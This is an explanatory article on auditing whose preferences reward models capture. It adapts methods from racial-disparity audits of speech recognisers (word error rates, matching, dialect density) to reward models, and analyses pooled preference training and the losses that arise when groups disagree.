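# Measuring whose preferences a reward model captures, with methods from speech recognition audits

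## What a reward model learns and what a speech recognition audit measures

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives each response to a prompt a numerical score. Developers train it on people's choices between AI responses, then use its scores in place of human judgments, mainly to train the language models behind chatbots. The people making these choices are often paid workers, and other people might have chosen differently. A reward model may therefore predict some groups' choices better than others', and a chatbot trained on its scores may suit some groups better than others.

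Speech recognition researchers have dealt with a similar problem. In 2020, a team measured errors separately for each group and found that five commercial speech-to-text programs made about twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. Earlier tests of overall accuracy did not require separate measurements. Much of this method, but not all, carries over to reward models. Which parts do depends on each system's inputs and outputs and on what counts as a mistake.

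### From one choice to a score

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers they like better, so models are trained on those choices instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the method, gives the example of a user who writes that they have a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One response bluntly tells them to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other is warmer, acknowledging that the situation is stressful and suggesting a single quick run-through before resting.

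An annotator (a person whose choices enter the dataset) reads these two candidate responses and picks the warm one. The record of that choice is a preference comparison. Some developers also ask how strong the preference is, on a five- or eight-point scale, but they commonly reduce the answer to a plain choice before training, which leaves a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Lambert points out that the chosen response need not be correct. The annotator has only marked it as the better of the two, and both might be wrong or both right.

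The reward model is itself a language model, with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a text into one number. Developers run the prompt through it twice, once with each response, and get two scores. To connect scores with choices they mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The probability that a person chooses A over B is then

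P(A over B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

Suppose the warm response scores 2.4 and the blunt one 1.4. The difference d is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 / 1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose the warm response about 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding 100 to both scores would still give 73%, because only the difference matters. A score on its own therefore has no meaning, and an audit has to compare which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher.

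Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, so each comparison shifts the scores slightly towards one annotator's choice. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's choice. If the model predicted a 73% chance that the annotator would choose the warm response, the penalty is 0.31 when they chose it and 1.31 when they chose the blunt one.

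The formula has terms for the prompt and the two responses, but none for the person who chose. Imagine that 100 annotators see the presentation example, and 73 choose the warm response. The best-fitting score difference is 1, whether all 100 are undecided and lean slightly towards warmth, or 73 always want warmth and 27 never do. In the second case, if those 27 share a dialect, a religion or a home country, the model will be wrong about that group on this prompt every time, and the scores won't show it. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) describes current practice as training towards a single "average" user, at the risk of flattening real differences of view.

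Once the reward model is trained, the annotators are no longer involved. The language model writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty limits how far the language model moves from its starting point. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI trained the reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts and then used 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. If the reward model learned from the comparisons to score warmth highly, the chatbot becomes warmer with everyone, including users who would have picked the blunt answer.

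Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It still fits one shared set of preferences to everyone's choices, so it does not account for which annotator made each choice.

### Where human comparisons enter training in 2026

When OpenAI built InstructGPT, people were the only reliable source of such comparisons. For much of mathematics and programming, developers now reward a language model when an automatic check finds the answer correct or the code passes its tests, so no comparisons are needed. For tasks with no such check, an AI judge can make the comparisons. Lambert puts the cost of one human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and the cost of one from an AI model at less than a cent.

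In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its current series of models, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek describes giving up the conventional reward model with its single score. DeepSeek uses rules and test cases to grade tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it prepares training data with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response, and trains the same language model both to write responses and to judge them against the rubrics. The laboratory reports good results with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

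Anthropic relies heavily on written principles to train its Claude models. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and behaviour that the company intends for Claude, and say the document plays a crucial role in training. For the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models it released in September and October, Anthropic (2026) names the constitution's values as the goal of post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant. Fortune (2026) reported that during training the model uses these principles to criticise and revise its own responses, and does not depend on human feedback alone. According to Anthropic's January 2026 announcement of the constitution, the model also produces "rankings of possible responses". These rankings can replace human annotators' preference comparisons.

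People still make some of these comparisons. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the crowd workers who help improve those models. How much weight their choices carry relative to AI-generated ones is not public for these models or most others. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI comparisons in the latest models is unknown, and that leading laboratories treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

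Lambert also offers a rule of thumb that human comparisons are noisy but have little bias, while AI comparisons are consistent but biased. Human comparisons may be a fair record of what the annotators wanted, but they fairly reflect what a wider public wants only if the annotators resemble that public.

AI judges need the same scrutiny as reward models. An auditor can give a judge two responses, note which it rates higher, and compare that with what people in some group chose. People also write the principles a judge follows, and a judge that follows them closely may still agree with some groups' choices more often than with others'. Automatic checks are the exception, because whether a proof is valid does not depend on who is asking, although people may still disagree about how clearly or politely it should be explained.

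### Word error rate and the audit by group

Speech recognition has a standard measure of error. An auditor takes a recording, has a person write down what the speaker said, and compares the machine's transcript with the human one. The word error rate is

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of words the machine replaced with other words, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the human transcript.

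Suppose a person transcribes a recording as "she told me to meet her by the old mill at noon", which is twelve words. A speech recognition system returns "she told me meet her by the old meal at noon time". It has deleted "to", substituted "meal" for "mill" and inserted "time", so the word error rate is 3 / 12, or 0.25. All three errors count equally, even though the missing "to" doesn't change the meaning and the wrong "meal" might send someone to the wrong place.

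In an audit by group, the auditor runs recordings of people whose group is known through the same recogniser and compares the groups' word error rates. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, did this with products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and found average word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. To make the groups comparable, they matched the recordings by length and by the speaker's age and gender. They needed only the transcripts that any customer could get, not access to the companies' training data or the products' inner workings.

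A single overall figure can hide a gap of this size. If nine in ten speakers had been white and everyone had spoken for the same length of time, the same recognisers would have had an overall error rate of about 0.21, only slightly higher than the rate for white speakers alone. Tests of reward models have the same weakness. Yang notes that the best models pick the designated better response more than 95% of the time on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. That average cannot show whether the remaining errors affect everyone equally, let alone whether other people would have designated the same responses as better.

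### The two measurements side by side

An audit of a reward model by group uses preference comparisons from people whose group is known, where a speech recognition audit uses recordings. The parts of the two audits correspond as follows.

| | Speech recogniser | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A recording of a person speaking | A prompt and two candidate responses |
| Output | A transcript | A score for each response |
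| Reference answer | A human transcript of the recording | The response that the person chose |
| Error | A word substituted, deleted or inserted | A comparison in which the rejected response scores higher |
| Figure for each group | Word error rate | Agreement rate |

The agreement rate is the share of a group's comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response the person chose. If members of a group made 400 comparisons and the model scored the chosen response higher in 260, the agreement rate is 65%. This is less impressive than it looks, because picking responses at random would match any group's choices about half the time. A speech recogniser that guessed words at random, by contrast, would get almost all of them wrong.

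The rows for input and reference answer understate how much the two tasks differ. A Black speaker and a white speaker give the recogniser different recordings, and a good enough recogniser could transcribe both perfectly. But two annotators from different groups can read the same prompt and responses and choose differently without either being mistaken. The reward model produces one pair of scores for that input, so whichever response it scores higher, its ranking will contradict one annotator's choice, and further training on the same design will not change that.

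An audit of a reward model therefore has to answer three questions. The first is who made the choices in the data, and whether they resemble the target population, the people whose preferences the model is supposed to represent. Lambert counts this among the field's open problems, along with how many people it takes to represent a population. The second is which groups' preferences the model predicts well, which can be measured by each group's agreement rate. The third is why the first two answers might differ. A group with no annotators in the data can still have a high agreement rate if its members mostly want what everybody else wants. A group with many annotators can have a low rate because a larger group wants the opposite or because its own members disagree.

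## How speech recognition audits found the error gap and narrowed down its cause

Koenecke and colleagues wanted recordings of Black and white speakers that differed in as little else as possible. They used two collections of interviews that linguists had made to study how Americans talk. The Corpus of Regional African American Language contains interviews with Black Americans who speak African American Language (AAL) to varying degrees. AAL, which linguists also call African American Vernacular English, is a variety of English with its own patterns of pronunciation and grammar. The team used interviews from Princeville, a rural and almost entirely Black community in North Carolina; Rochester, New York; and Washington, DC. The interviews with white speakers came from Voices of California, some from Sacramento, the state capital, and some from Humboldt County, a mostly white rural area.

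The team used existing transcripts by human experts as the reference answers for both collections. They first edited the transcripts so that differences in spelling would not count as errors. They changed "aks" to "ask", because no recogniser spells the word the way some AAL speakers pronounce it. They also removed "um" and swear words, which the products handle in different ways. Such choices affect the error rate, and people can dispute what the correct transcript is.

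The team cut snippets of 5 to 50 seconds from the interviews, choosing stretches where only the interviewee spoke. This gave 4,445 snippets from Black speakers and 4,372 from white speakers, but the two sets were not yet comparable. Recognisers tend to do worse with men than with women, for example, so a set with more men would have a higher error rate whatever the speakers' race.

The researchers used propensity-score matching to reduce differences in age, gender and snippet length between the Black and white groups. They fitted a formula that predicts how likely a speaker is to be Black from the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length. They then paired each snippet with one from the other group that had almost the same predicted probability, using no snippet twice and dropping those without a match. Within a pair, age, gender and length barely help predict which speaker is Black,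 so across all pairs the two groups have similar mixes of all three. The matching left 2,141 snippets per group, from 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The matched snippets averaged 17 seconds and totaled 19.8 hours.

According to an article about the audit by Stanford News, the university's news service, the team paid for the online services of Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft in spring 2019, like any other customer, and built an iPhone app to use Apple's free recogniser. The companies did not disclose whether assistants such as Siri and Alexa ran on the same versions, so the results may not apply to those assistants.

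### What the average error rate hides

The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, and all five products had higher error rates for Black speakers. Microsoft's recogniser, the most accurate, had error rates of 0.27 for Black speakers and 0.15 for white speakers. Apple's, the least accurate, had rates of 0.45 and 0.23. Even Apple's error rate for white speakers was lower than Microsoft's for Black speakers.

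An average error rate of 0.35 could mean that every transcript has about a third of its words wrong, or that many transcripts are fine and others are useless. Koenecke and colleagues therefore looked at the whole distribution. They averaged each snippet's error rate over the five products and assumed that a transcript was unusable if more than half its words were wrong. By that standard, 23% of the Black speakers' snippets were unusable, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'.

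That is a ratio of about 14, while the ratio of the averages is less than 2. The gap is wider at the threshold because many of the Black speakers' snippets were already close to it and hardly any of the white speakers' were, so a moderate difference in the average put many more of the Black speakers' snippets above it. A tail measure like this depends on where the auditor sets the threshold, so the team plotted the share of snippets above every possible error rate. A reader who thinks 0.3 is already too high can look up the share above 0.3.

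Error rates also differed by gender, especially among Black speakers. The rate was 0.41 for Black men and 0.30 for Black women, compared with 0.21 for white men and 0.17 for white women. The team had matched Black speakers with white speakers, but not men with women, so it checked this result with a regression that accounted for age, gender and snippet length. The difference between men and women was still much larger among Black speakers.

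The results by site were less expected. Two of the three sites with Black speakers had far higher error rates than California, but the third, Rochester, did not.

| Site | Speakers | Median word error rate | Average dialect density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville | 21 Black | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | 0.31 | 0.088 |
| Rochester | 13 Black | 0.20 | 0.047 |
| Sacramento | 17 white | 0.18 | not measured |
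| Humboldt County | 25 white | 0.15 | not measured |

Dialect density, in the last column, is the number of dialect features in a passage divided by its number of words. To measure it, a linguist familiar with AAL listened to 50 snippets from each of the three sites with Black speakers and noted every AAL feature. One Princeville speaker said, "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name." The linguist counted three features of pronunciation (a dropped final consonant in "at", a hard consonant at the start of "that", and a weakened "r" in "enterprise") and two of grammar ("name" without a plural "s", and "done" to mark a completed action). Five features in 13 words give a density of 0.38.

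Two other linguists each coded ten of the same snippets, and the densities they measured correlated with the first linguist's at 0.92 and 0.74. The measure depends somewhat on who codes the snippets, but is still usable.

Dialect density explains why Rochester was an exception. The Black speakers interviewed there used few AAL features, and the recognisers transcribed them about as well as white Californians. Across the 150 snippets, those with more dialect features tended to have more errors. Dialect density also fits the gender result, since the Black men averaged 0.13 and the women 0.096. A recogniser processes only the sound, and many Black Americans speak in ways that it transcribes well. An audit that compared only racial groups would have found the gap but not its link to dialect. However, 13 speakers are too few to show whether Black residents of Rochester generally talk this way,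 and Koenecke and colleagues don't claim that they do.

### Vocabulary, grammar or sound

Speech recognisers of that time typically combined two models. An acoustic model, trained on recordings, linked sounds to words. A language model, trained on text, estimated which words were likely to follow one another. The audit team could not look inside the commercial products to see which model was failing, so they tested the possible explanations from outside.

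Missing vocabulary could not explain the error gap of 16 percentage points between Black and white speakers. A recogniser cannot correctly transcribe a word outside its vocabulary, so the team checked whether the Black speakers had used such words. They reconstructed each product's vocabulary by listing every word that appeared in any of its transcripts. Google's list had 8,852 different words and covered at least 98.7% of the words the Black speakers said and 98.6% of the words the white speakers said. Coverage was similar for the other four products.

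The language models might still have been at fault, if they treated the word sequences of AAL as improbable and replaced them with something more standard. The usual measure of how well a language model predicts a text is perplexity. For a text of N words, x₁ to x_N, it is

perplexity = exp( −[1 / (N − 1)] × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ), summed from i = 2 to N,

where P is the probability that the model assigned to each word given the words before it. If a model gave every word a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50, as though it had been choosing among 50 equally likely words each time. Lower is better.

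Koenecke and colleagues did not have access to the companies' own language models, so they used three public ones instead. All three predicted the Black speakers' words better than the white speakers'. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the average perplexity was 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers. This is probably partly because the Black speakers in the sample used fewer different words (5,651 against 6,280), which makes the next word easier to predict. If the language models had been the only source of error, the Black speakers should have had the better transcripts.

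This suggests that the language models don't cause the overall gap, to the extent that the stand-ins resemble the real ones. It doesn't show that they handle AAL grammar well. One speaker's phrase "he a pastor" had a perplexity of 305 under GPT-2, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". Such constructions hardly affect the average because they are rare. The coded snippets averaged about 3.5 features of pronunciation but only half a feature of grammar. Martin and Tang (2020) studied one such construction, the habitual "be", as in "he be working" for "he is usually working". They tested Google's recogniser and an open-source one, and both did worse on the habitual "be" than on other uses of the word, according to the literature review *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (2022). Grammar therefore causes some errors but cannot account for most of the gap.

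The remaining possible cause was the sound of the speech. To test this, Koenecke and colleagues searched the interviews for phrases of five to eight words that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age had both happened to say, such as "and my mother was a". They found 206. The words and grammar were identical within each pair, so neither could cause a difference in error rates.

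Even on identical phrases, the recognisers made about twice as many errors when the speaker was Black. Microsoft's error rates were 0.13 for Black speakers and 0.07 for white speakers, Amazon's were 0.18 and 0.08, and Apple's were 0.28 and 0.12. Auditors call a comparison a matched test when it changes one feature of the input and holds the rest fixed. This match was imperfect because the speakers came from different interviews in different places. But the words were the same, so the difference had to come from something in the audio, and the obvious candidates were pronunciation, rhythm and pitch.

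Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the gap came mainly from the acoustic models, probably because the models were trained on too little audio from Black speakers. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger. The researchers tested where the failure arose, but they inferred the reason for it without access to the training data.

### Region and recording quality

All the Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and all the white speakers in California, so Koenecke and colleagues acknowledged that some of the gap might reflect regional speech. They gave two reasons to doubt that region explained much of it: errors rose with dialect density among the Black speakers, and Sacramento and Humboldt had similar error rates even though one is a city and the other a remote rural county. They still asked for a study of Black and white speakers from the same region.

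Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, carried out such a study with 16 long-term residents of Washington State, four from each of four ethnic groups. The speakers read words aloud in the frame "write ... today", so that region, words and recording conditions were the same for everyone. In 2022 the researchers ran the recordings through the recognisers of Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM. The average error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for Mexican American speakers.

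The gap between Black and white speakers still appears among speakers from one region, but it is much smaller than in the 2020 audit, and IBM's recogniser showed no gap. This is probably partly because people use fewer dialect features when reading single words aloud than in conversation. With four speakers per group, one unusual voice could also shift the result considerably. The study adds detail about the sounds involved. Many errors for African American speakers coincided with particular vowels, for instance where a speaker pronounced "pin" and "pen" alike, or pronounced "cot" and "caught" differently when many others in the region do not.

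Recording quality is harder to dismiss as a cause. Interviewers recorded the Princeville speakers on cassette tape in 2004, and those at the other four sites on digital equipment a decade or more later. Koenecke and colleagues mentioned this difference but thought it unlikely to matter. *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (Li, Cohen and Pakhomov, 2024) tested whether it did, using Whisper, OpenAI's openly available recogniser. Whisper got 56% of the words wrong on the Princeville interviews and 29% wrong on 316 utterances by Black residents of Princeville from a documentary film about the town. People in the film talk about everyday topics much as they do in the interviews, but they were recorded on professional equipment.

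Different people speak in the film, and its makers may have picked the clearest passages, so the tape may not account for the whole difference. But it probably accounts for much of it, which weakens the evidence from dialect density. Princeville had both the densest dialect and the worst recordings, so some of the apparent effect of dialect may be due to cassette tape. Li and colleagues also found that the language of the Princeville interviews differed most from that of the other sites, which makes the two explanations even harder to separate there.

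The gap also appears without Princeville. More than half of the Black speakers came from Washington, DC, where interviewers recorded them digitally in 2016, the same year as the speakers in Rochester. The median error rate was 0.31 in Washington and 0.20 in Rochester, a difference that tape cannot explain, and dialect density was almost twice as high in Washington. Without the cassettes, however, the overall gap would probably have been somewhat below 16 points.

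### Why an audit needs both errors and ratios

Speech recognisers have improved a great deal since 2019. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine openly available models on Fair-Speech, a dataset from Meta. It holds about 26,500 recordings of people in the United States who reported their own ethnicity. They all read from the same set of sentences, so differences in vocabulary play no part. Of the seven ethnic groups, Black speakers had the highest error rate with all nine models. The difference from white speakers was clearly larger than chance would produce for every model except the largest version of Whisper.

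One of the nine, wav2vec2, turns sound into letters without a language model, and it too made far more errors for Black speakers. Because the sentences were held constant and no language model was involved, the gap must come from how the system handles sound. This supports the 2020 diagnosis by a different method. Ginjala and colleagues found no sign that building a large language model into a recogniser widens the racial gap, a possibility they tested because such models learn mostly from standard written English.

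Their figures also show how hard it is to say which recogniser is fairest. The table gives word error rates in per cent for five of the nine recognisers, with the differences and ratios calculated from them.

| Recogniser | Black speakers | White speakers | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2-large | 41.59 | 26.25 | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 12.09 | 7.57 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
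| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 11.01 | 3.00 | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.25 | 9.42 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.45 | 2.79 | 5.7 | 3.0 |

Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest error rate for Black speakers of all nine models, but it made three times as many errors for them as for white speakers. Judged by this ratio alone, it is much worse than wav2vec2, which gets two in five words wrong for Black speakers. Ginjala and colleagues call wav2vec2's result "low-accuracy parity".

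Reporting the difference in points instead of the ratio helps with wav2vec2 but not in general. Suppose a company replaces Whisper-large-v3 with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. The error rate falls by 1.8 points for Black speakers and by 6.6 points for white speakers, so the difference between them grows from 0.8 to 5.7 points and the ratio from 1.1 to 3.0. Someone who saw only the gap, in either form, would conclude that the change had hurt Black users, when in fact it helped both groups but gave white users most of the benefit. The error rate for Black speakers alone wouldn't show that imbalance.

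Ratios also become unstable when errors are rare. If one group's error rate falls from 2% to 1% and the other's stays at 4%, the ratio doubles although neither group is worse off. A ratio can also fall because transcripts get worse for everyone. When Ginjala and colleagues blanked out 30% of the audio in each recording, the overall error rate of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B rose from about 5% to 34%, yet the ratio between the worst-served and best-served ethnic groups fell for all nine models. The researchers recommend reporting each group's error rate together with a relative measure.

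The ratio also depends on which groups are compared. In the table, Whisper-large-v3 has a ratio of 1.1 between Black and white speakers. That ratio is close to 1 because its error rates for both groups were high compared with those for other groups. Its error rate for Asian speakers was only 3.3%, so the ratio between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates was 3.1, slightly higher than that of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. An auditor who chooses the comparison group after seeing the results could make the same recogniser look fair or unfair.

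Speakers in Fair-Speech read prepared sentences, while those in the 2020 audit talked freely, so comparing the two sets of figures can't show how far the gap has closed. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, measured change over time by running 16 recognisers released between October 2021 and November 2025 on the same eight datasets of accented English. For each dataset, they subtracted the error rate for a standard accent (mainstream American or southern British) from the rate for the accent with the most errors. The average difference ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish speakers, to 26, for Vietnamese speakers. It shrank reliably over the four years in only two of the eight datasets.

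Some new systems did much worse than older ones with particular accents. On one dataset, the error rate for speakers whose first language is Nkore, a language of Uganda, was 65 points higher with a 2023 system from Meta than with a 2022 version of Whisper. Meta had designed its system to cover more languages rather than to achieve record accuracy in English. Developers usually check that a new system has not become worse on the standard tests, but they can easily miss a loss on a minority accent. Metzger and colleagues found that only 12 of the 61 test results in the developers' technical reports came from datasets chosen to cover a range of accents.

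### Voice models that answer questions

Newer commercial products can reply to speech directly, often without showing the user a transcript, so an auditor may be unable to count word errors. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, audited two of them, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live, by asking comprehension questions. They wrote 120 short texts, each with a question, and had a speech synthesiser read every text in 24 voices that combined two genders, three age bands and four accents. Four speaking styles brought the total to 11,520 trials per model. Since every voice read every text, differences in content could not affect the comparison between voices.

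OpenAI's model answered 93.8% of the questions correctly when the voice had a General American accent, 91.2% with an Indian accent, 89.6% with a Spanish accent and 88.1% with a Mandarin accent, a gap of 5.7 points between best and worst. The accents came in the same order for Google's model, from 94.6% down to 89.8%, a gap of 4.8 points. To see whether chance could explain these gaps, Shamsaie and Modarressi repeatedly shuffled the accent labels among the voices and recalculated the gap. Fewer than one shuffle in a thousand produced a gap as large as the real one. They kept each voice's recordings together when shuffling, because 480 recordings of one voice still represent only one speaker.

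Here too, how large the gap looks depends on the measure. OpenAI's model was right 93.8% of the time for the best-served accent and 88.1% for the worst-served. The ratio of these accuracies is 1.06, which seems negligible, but the model was wrong 1.9 times as often for the worst-served accent, which seems as bad as the recognisers of 2019.

The study's main weakness is that Google's synthesiser produced all 24 voices, and its version of a Mandarin accent may be harder or easier to understand than the accents of real Mandarin speakers. OpenAI's model also showed a gap, which suggests that the effect is not limited to Google's models transcribing Google's voices. Shamsaie and Modarressi also compared ten open speech models on synthetic and real recordings and got nearly the same ranking, but they report no such check for the two commercial products. None of the voices spoke AAL, so the study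 does not show whether the gap that Koenecke and colleagues found persists in these products.

Transcription errors can also affect systems that use the transcripts. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) studied software that rates how well tutors talk to their students. The software gave Black tutors higher ratings when it used human transcripts, but this advantage no longer appeared when it used machine transcripts, which contained more errors for Black tutors. A reward model's errors can likewise spread to the chatbot trained on its scores.

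### Steps that a reward model audit can copy

An auditor of a reward model would have to adapt most of these methods, because the data are choices and not recordings. The procedure would go roughly like this:

1. Collect preference comparisons from people who have stated which groups they belong to, and use comparisons that played no part in training the model. An outside auditor also needs the model's scores. Anybody could buy transcripts from Amazon or Google, but a developer that keeps its reward model private has to supply the scores itself.

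2. Have every group judge the same prompts and candidate responses, as everyone in Fair-Speech read from the same sentences. If people wrote their own prompts, match the groups on topic and length, and on age and gender where these are not the subject of the audit.

3. Decide before looking at the results which groups to compare, and then publish the figures for all of them.

4. Give each group's agreement rate, the agreement gap in points, and the ratio of disagreements. If a model agrees with 75% of one group's choices and 70% of another's, the gap is 5 points and it disagrees with the second group 1.2 times as often. A gap of about the same size gave a ratio of 1.9 in the voice models, where errors were rarer, so nobody should compare such ratios between the two fields.

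5. Report a tail measure, such as the share of people in each group whose choices the model matches no more often than a coin toss would. This takes many comparisons per person, because someone who made only ten could easily fall below half by bad luck.

6. Split the groups further, for instance into men and women, and measure the trait that might matter as well as the label. For dialect, that could be the dialect density of the prompts people write. For religion, it could be how often they attend services.

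7. Look for the cause by holding one thing fixed at a time. If a gap appears when people judge responses to their own prompts and vanishes when everyone judges the same pairs, the prompts were responsible. If it remains, the auditor knows less than Koenecke and colleagues did after their 206 phrases, because the groups may simply want different things.

8. Repeat the audit with the same comparisons whenever the developer releases a new reward model, since a better average is no guarantee that every group has gained.

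## What counts as an error when people disagree

Unlike a speech recogniser, a reward model cannot be right for everyone when people want opposite things. A low agreement rate for a group may therefore mean that the developer trained the model badly, that the group wants something different from most other annotators, or that its members disagree among themselves. These problems need different remedies, so an auditor has to tell them apart.

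### How far people agree on a transcript

Transcripts are less settled than a word error rate suggests. Besides respelling "aks", Koenecke and colleagues changed "gonna" to "going to" and "tryna" to "trying to". Human transcribers had marked something as unintelligible in 16% of the Black speakers' snippets and 11% of the white speakers'. The team deleted these marks, and got nearly the same results when it left those snippets out.

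Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024), in *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, measured how much such conventions matter. For ten hours of interviews in AAL, they compared the linguists' original transcripts with three that they ordered from transcription companies. When they scored one human transcript against another, the word error rate was between 10% and 20%. The largest source of differences was whether the transcriber had kept fillers, repetitions and false starts, followed by AAL grammar. One company told its transcribers to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken", which is hard to follow when a speaker says "he a pastor". A recogniser's error rate could change by about 5 percentage points depending on which human transcript was the reference.

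That is large compared with a racial gap of 16 points, although cleaning the transcripts removes some of it. But auditors can deal with the problem by applying one convention to everyone. Once they decide how to write "gonna", each recording has more or less one right transcript, and the right transcript for a Black speaker does not make a white speaker's wrong. Preferences have no such convention. If an auditor told all annotators to choose the warmer response, they would agree, but their choices would no longer show what they wanted.

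### Ceiling, conflict loss and learning loss

If a group's members differ among themselves, no scoring rule can match all their choices. The ceiling is the highest agreement rate that any rule could reach with the group. Let q be the share of the group that chooses response 1 in some comparison. The best a rule can do is to score the more popular response higher, which matches either q or 1 − q of the choices, whichever is larger. So

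ceiling = the average of max(q, 1 − q) over all comparisons.

If 80% of the members choose the same response in every comparison, the highest agreement rate a model can reach is 80%.

A group's shortfall is its ceiling minus its agreement rate. Conflict loss is the part of the shortfall that arises because one shared score cannot satisfy groups that want opposite things. Learning loss is the rest, which more or better training of the shared reward model could remove. Neither name is an established term.

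Suppose group A supplies 70% of the comparisons in a dataset and group B supplies 30%. In half of the comparisons, both groups choose the first response 80% of the time. In the other half, A chooses the first response and B chooses the second, each 80% of the time. Both groups have a ceiling of 80%.

Where the groups want the same thing, 80% of all choices are for response 1. Where they conflict, the figure is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. Response 1 has a majority in both cases, so a reward model trained on the pooled data always scores it higher. The model agrees with A 80% of the time, which is A's ceiling. It agrees with B 80% of the time on the shared half and 20% on the contested half, or 50% overall. B's shortfall of 30 points is all conflict loss, because the model fits the pooled data perfectly. The model's average agreement rate over all the data is 71%, which doesn't show that its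 agreement with B is no better than chance.

Now suppose that B's members write the shared prompts in their own dialect, and that the model misranks one pair in six because it handles the dialect badly. Agreement with B on the shared half falls from 80% to 70%, and B's overall rate falls from 50% to 45%. That 5-point drop in the overall rate is learning loss. An auditor who saw only the 80% for A and the 45% for B might ask for better training on B's dialect, which could recover 5 points of the 35-point gap.

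More comparisons from B might well recover those 5 points, but they won't recover any of the other 30 until B supplies more than half of the data. The table does not include learning loss.

| B's share of the data | Choices for response 1 on the contested half | Score of response 1 minus score of response 2 | Agreement with A | Agreement with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 80% | 50% |
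| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 80% | 50% |
| 45% | 53% | 0.12 | 80% | 50% |
| 55% | 47% | −0.12 | 50% | 80% |
| 70% | 38% | −0.49 | 50% | 80% |

The score difference shrinks as B's share approaches half, but the ranking stays the same. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a limit of the Bradley–Terry formula, which can represent disagreement only by moving the two scores closer together.

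Even a small difference in score can have a large effect on the chatbot. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), gives the ideal result of reinforcement learning, in which the probability of each response is proportional to its starting probability times exp(β × score). A weaker penalty for moving away from the starting point means a larger β. If a chatbot is equally likely to give either response at first, β is 10, and B makes up 30% of the data, the chatbot ends up giving response 1 about 99% of the time, although only 62% of the choices favoured it.

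The ranking flips at exactly half because the two groups are equally united. If A chose response 1 only 60% of the time and B chose response 2 95% of the time, B's preference would prevail with just over 18% of the data. Real comparisons vary in how united each group is, so a group's agreement rate would probably rise gradually with its share of the data.

In speech recognition, adding recordings of AAL can reduce errors for its speakers without contradicting anyone else's recordings. The same holds for a reward model when the prompt shows what the person wants. If people who like blunt answers ask for them, the model can score bluntness highly for those prompts and warmth highly for others. Conflict loss arises when people who want different things write the same prompt. Giving group B's comparisons more weight in training would then only move the loss to group A, while separate scores for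 each group could avoid it.

### What pooled training computes

With just two responses, pooled training follows the majority. *Differential Voting* (2026) restates the classical result that if more than half of the choices favour one response, the scores that minimise the training penalty put that response ahead. But most prompts have many possible responses, and the ranking can then go against the majority.

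In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They proved that pooled Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each response any score.

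Once training has minimized the penalty, the model's predicted average win rate for each response equals that response's average win rate in the data. A response's predicted win rate rises with its score, so the response with the highest average win rate must have the highest score.

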